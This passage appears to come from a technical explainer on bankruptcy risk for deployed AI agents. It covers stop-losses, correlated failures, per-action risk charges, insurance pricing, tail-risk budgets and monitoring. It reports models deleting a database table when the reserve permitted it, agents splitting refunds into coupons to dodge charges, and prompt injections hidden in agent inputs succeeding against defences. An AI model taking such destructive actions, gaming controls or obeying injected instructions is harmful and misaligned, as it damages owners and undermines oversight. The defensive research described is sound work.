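|---|---|---|---|
| No stop-loss | 0% | 6.6% | – |
| $50 | 6% | 2.4% | 31% |
| $100 | 10% | 0.9% | 43% |
| $200 | 18% | 0.1% | 64% |

A $200 stop-loss almost eliminates bankruptcy, but most of the agents it stops would have recovered without help. The remaining bankruptcies come from single losses that take the balance from above the stop-loss to below zero. These losses are rare here because the average loss is $40. No stop-loss this agent could have would protect it from a $5,000 mistake, so the owner also needs a limit on each transaction.

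An evaluator should report human takeovers and bankruptcies separately, along with how far each loss exceeded the limit. Treating a takeover like a server failure would make the survival curve too optimistic, because humans stop the agents that are closest to ruin.

### One agent or a hundred

Average performance is a good guide for an owner of many small, independent agents. Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of ruin per year. Each agent that survives the year earns $5,000, and each one that fails costs $10,000. About five agents fail in a typical year, give or take two, and the owner expects to earn $425,000. The owner would lose money only if at least 34 failed, which is practically impossible. A reserve that covers 11 failures is enough in 99% of years. This owner should probably choose the agents with the highest average profit, and might waste money by protecting each one from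 ruin.

If all 100 agents run the same model and a single shock would ruin them together, there is instead a 5% chance of losing all 100, at a cost of $1 million. The expected profit is $425,000 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

Most groups of agents fall somewhere in between. If *N* agents each have ruin probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

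√(*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*])

For the 100 agents, this is about 2 if *ρ* is 0, 7 if *ρ* is 0.1 and 22 if *ρ* is 1. When *ρ* is 0.1, the 100 agents spread risk only as well as about nine independent ones, and adding more agents can't raise that number above ten.

### Evidence on shared failures

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Using several providers may help less than an owner expects. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 64 trading scenarios and found that their decisions were correlated even after accounting for the gap between the price and the true value. The correlation was stronger for more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models would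 leave about half of a single model's variance. The analysis used 21 pairs formed from only seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than its significance levels suggest.

Similar behaviour can help as well as harm. In the same study's simulated market, prices stayed closer to the true value as AI traders replaced ones that traded at random. But when every AI trader read the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline.

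Models can also make correlated errors without sharing a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation would occur among any competent forecasters, because a surprising event makes them all wrong in the same direction.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) count how often two models give the same wrong answer, then subtract the agreement expected by chance, given the models' error rates and how tempting each wrong answer is. They measure the similarity of two models by how well text from one helps to compress text from the other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement among 38 models averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar.

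None of these figures is a correlation between bankruptcies. To estimate one, an evaluator should collect:

- a list of what the agents share, including model versions, prompts, suppliers and payment services
- the share of agents that each common shock ruins, such as a faulty model update or a trick that somebody publishes
- the dates and causes of real failures and near misses, to see whether they cluster
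- how often two agents fail in the same year, compared with chance

The correlation between two agents' failures, *ρ*, can be calculated from how often each fails and how often both fail. If each agent has a 5% ruin probability and both agents in a pair fail 0.7% of the time, *ρ* is (0.007 − 0.05²)/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.09. Independent agents would both fail 0.25% of the time. Both rates are so low that it takes a lot of data to distinguish them, so tests of common shocks are likely to be more informative.

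Failures can also spread between agents, for example if they sell to each other or share passwords. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows that this spread has a threshold. If each failure causes 0.5 others on average, one initial failure leads to about two in total. At 0.9 it leads to about ten, and above 1 it can cause much of the group to fail.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, conclude that monitoring can't reduce the risk from a shared model when the harm is irreversible. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that review never stops an irreversible action in time. The assumption is reasonable for an alert sent after a payment, but not for a system that holds the payment until somebody approves it.

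### Charging for each action

Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes giving an agent a reserve and charging it for each risky action before the action takes place. The contract sets a safe alternative in advance. For a large payment, this might be a draft for a human to approve. The charge is

risk of the loss if the agent acts − risk of the loss under the safe alternative

If the reserve covers the charge, the software deducts it and allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the safe alternative or asks a human. A $300 charge reduces a $1,000 reserve to $700 even if the action goes well, so an agent gradually uses up its authority. Reading data and making small payments incur no charge.

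A theorem in Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) guarantees that, if the charges are high enough, the extra risk from the allowed actions stays within the reserve with high probability. This condition is demanding because, under Chen's standard method, keeping the total chance of an undercharge to 5% over 100 actions means each charge can have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low. The loss estimates can come from a simulator, a causal model or past records. Chen's preferred risk measure averages an exponential of the loss, as Lundberg's bound does, so it becomes infinite for heavy-tailed losses unless something caps them.

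Chen tested the system on four kinds of work. The table shows the reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority, with each action weighted by its risk.

| Work | Reserve for 50% authority | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 289 | five simulated cases |
| Online retail | 576 | 30 published records |
| Airline bookings | 1,014 | 30 published records |
| Database changes | 6,457 | 360 recorded sequences |

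In the refund test, the average loss was $302 without controls. With a reserve of 400, the system released 63% of authority and the average loss fell to $52. The simulator penalized wrongly refusing a customer, so the system couldn't do well just by blocking everything.

In the database test, a 4% larger reserve quadrupled the average loss. With a reserve of 6,250, the average loss was $227 and no agent carried out a destructive action, such as deleting a table. With 6,500, 53% of the sequences included a destructive action and the average loss was $947, about the same as with no limit. An evaluator who tested only the lower reserve would miss this increase.

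Chen also ran three models on a real database in 150 trials. The system prevented the entire loss in all 30 trials that used the safe alternatives and a reserve of 500. This shows that the software enforces its limit, but not that its charges are accurate, because the system charged about 6,400 for deleting a table and a reserve of 500 could never have allowed it. With a reserve of 6,500, the two OpenAI models each deleted the table in all five of their trials, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five.

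An agent may be able to avoid the charge by splitting an action into smaller ones. In an early version, a $500 refund had a charge of 675, but ten $50 coupons were free. Chen fixed this by charging 1.5 times the part of the customer's running total above $50 and checking the whole group of coupons before issuing any. The fix works only if the system recognises that the coupons belong together, so an agent might still avoid the charge by using several customer accounts.

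The loss amounts are part of each test's design, and none of these charges come from insurance claims, so a reserve of 289 for refunds isn't a recommendation for a real shop.

### Insurance priced from tool-use records

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing insurance based on what an agent does and for whom, since the same file edit might be harmless for one customer but very costly for a bank. The method scores each action in the agent's record on how irreversible it is, how much it affects, how uncertain it is, when it occurs, and how clearly the agent caused the result. Fixed rules then combine these scores with the value of the customer's assets to estimate the chance and size of a claim.

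If *L* is the insurer's loss, the premium is

(1 + *θ*) × E[*L*] + *λ* × CVaR₉₅(*L*)

where CVaR₉₅ covers the worst 5% of cases, *θ* is a general margin and *λ* is the price of tail risk. For example, suppose an agent has a 2% chance of causing a $20,000 loss. The policy makes the owner pay the first $1,000 and limits the insurer's payment to $10,000. The expected claim is $200 and the CVaR is $4,000. With *θ* at 0.2 and *λ* at 0.3, the premium is $1,440, of which $1,200 is for the tail.

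The owner would still have to pay $10,000 of the $20,000 loss, so this policy wouldn't save a shop with $5,000 in the bank. A late payment from the insurer could also close the shop. An evaluator should therefore apply the policy's limits and payment delays to the simulated runs before concluding that it reduces the probability of ruin.

In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 jobs, Xu and colleagues' method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with $17,700 for charging every customer of a product the same price. The simulated losses came from the method's own rules, so the result shows that knowing the customer and the agent's actions makes pricing more accurate if those rules are right. It does not show that the premiums would match real claims.

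Accurate prices didn't reduce the losses. In a test on 1,000 real records of coding agents, Xu and colleagues also used the scores to decide when to review an action or run it in a protected copy of the system. This lowered the CVaR by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers did equally well but reviewed 51% of the jobs, compared with 19% for the score-based method. The dollar losses were again estimates.

Insurers can be ruined too. Premiums covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of cases when *λ* was 0.3. Raising *λ* to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

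No database of settled claims for AI agents exists yet, so Xu and colleagues estimated the size of losses from 31 public cases. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels that the method assigned, which supports its rules but not its dollar amounts. The method applies only to agents with a fixed job and limited permissions.

Insurance is least likely to cover the losses that an owner of many agents most needs to insure. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models, because such a failure could affect every customer at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover the largest shared loss. Policies would therefore mainly cover independent failures, which an owner of 100 agents can absorb. An owner with only one agent may still find such a policy valuable.

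### A shared risk budget for a workflow

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits tail risk over a whole task. Before each step, the system samples several possible results of the proposed action and scores the risk of each. It then averages the worst scores, giving more weight to the very worst, and compares this average with what remains of a risk budget shared by all the steps.

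If the average is below the remaining budget, the agent proceeds. If it equals the budget, the agent takes that step and then stops. If it is higher, the system rejects the action, returns to the previous state and asks for another action. After about three failed attempts, the system gives a safe standard reply and ends the task.

Pan and colleagues tested this against attackers who hide instructions in the agent's inputs. The table shows averages for four models.

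| Measure | No defence | Shared tail budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the user's request that succeed | 77% | 45% |
| Attacks in data the agent reads that succeed | 49% | 30% |
| Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | 62% | 64% |

With GPT-5.2, 48% of attacks in the user's request succeeded under the full method, which uses the tail, compared with 78% when the system used an ordinary average instead. With a larger budget, the agents completed more tasks, but more attacks also succeeded.

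A 45% attack success rate is still far too high for an agent that strangers can contact repeatedly. If attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 95% of the time. The budget is measured in risk scores from fixed rules and a language model rather than in dollars, so it can't be compared with the agent's cash. With 20 samples, for instance, there is only an 18% chance of seeing a result that occurs 1% of the time.

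### Monitoring after deployment

Live results should gradually replace simulated ones, because a real year is better evidence than a simulated one. Suppose an agent was ruined in 8 of 200 simulated one-year runs, or 4%, and then three of 30 real shops fail in their first year. If the evaluator counts ten simulated runs as one real year, the combined estimate is 3.8 in 50, or 7.6%, compared with 11 in 230, or 4.8%, if every run and shop counts equally. The right weight for simulated runs is a matter of judgement, so it makes sense to report the estimate for several weights.

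The owner of a single agent can't wait for bankruptcies to judge its risk, but can count its losses. If the agent normally has one loss every ten days, the owner should expect nine in 90 days. An alarm set at 15 losses would go off about 4% of the time if the loss rate hadn't changed, and 79% of the time if it had doubled. With four such checks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is about 16%.

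*Belief at Risk* updates the probability of each possible market state as new evidence arrives. The same approach can update the probability of ruin. Suppose a harsh market brings an average of six losses a month and a 50% probability of ruin, while a calm market brings an average of three losses a month and a 10% probability of ruin. If there is a 10% chance that the market is harsh and it is otherwise calm, the overall probability of ruin is 14%. After a month with seven losses, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a harsh market to 41% and the overall probability of ruin to 27%.

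The same work estimates the effect of a safeguard by comparing incidents before and after its introduction. A fall from 100 incidents a year to 20 gives an effectiveness of 80%. This estimate can mislead if the market improved at the same time. The safeguard may also have stopped only small mistakes, so an owner should count large losses separately.

The evaluator needs new runs when the model or prompt changes, or when a new kind of shock appears. If a known shock only becomes more or less common, the evaluator may be able to reweight old runs instead. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so loss records quickly become out of date. They suggest using regular evaluation results in place of missing claims data.

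An owner with 100 shops can also introduce a new model in ten of them first. If the new model has a fault that closes 20% of shops within a month, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will close in that month, while the other 90 are still running the old model. This trial would miss a fault that takes six months to cause a bankruptcy, so the owner should also compare the two groups' losses and cash balances.
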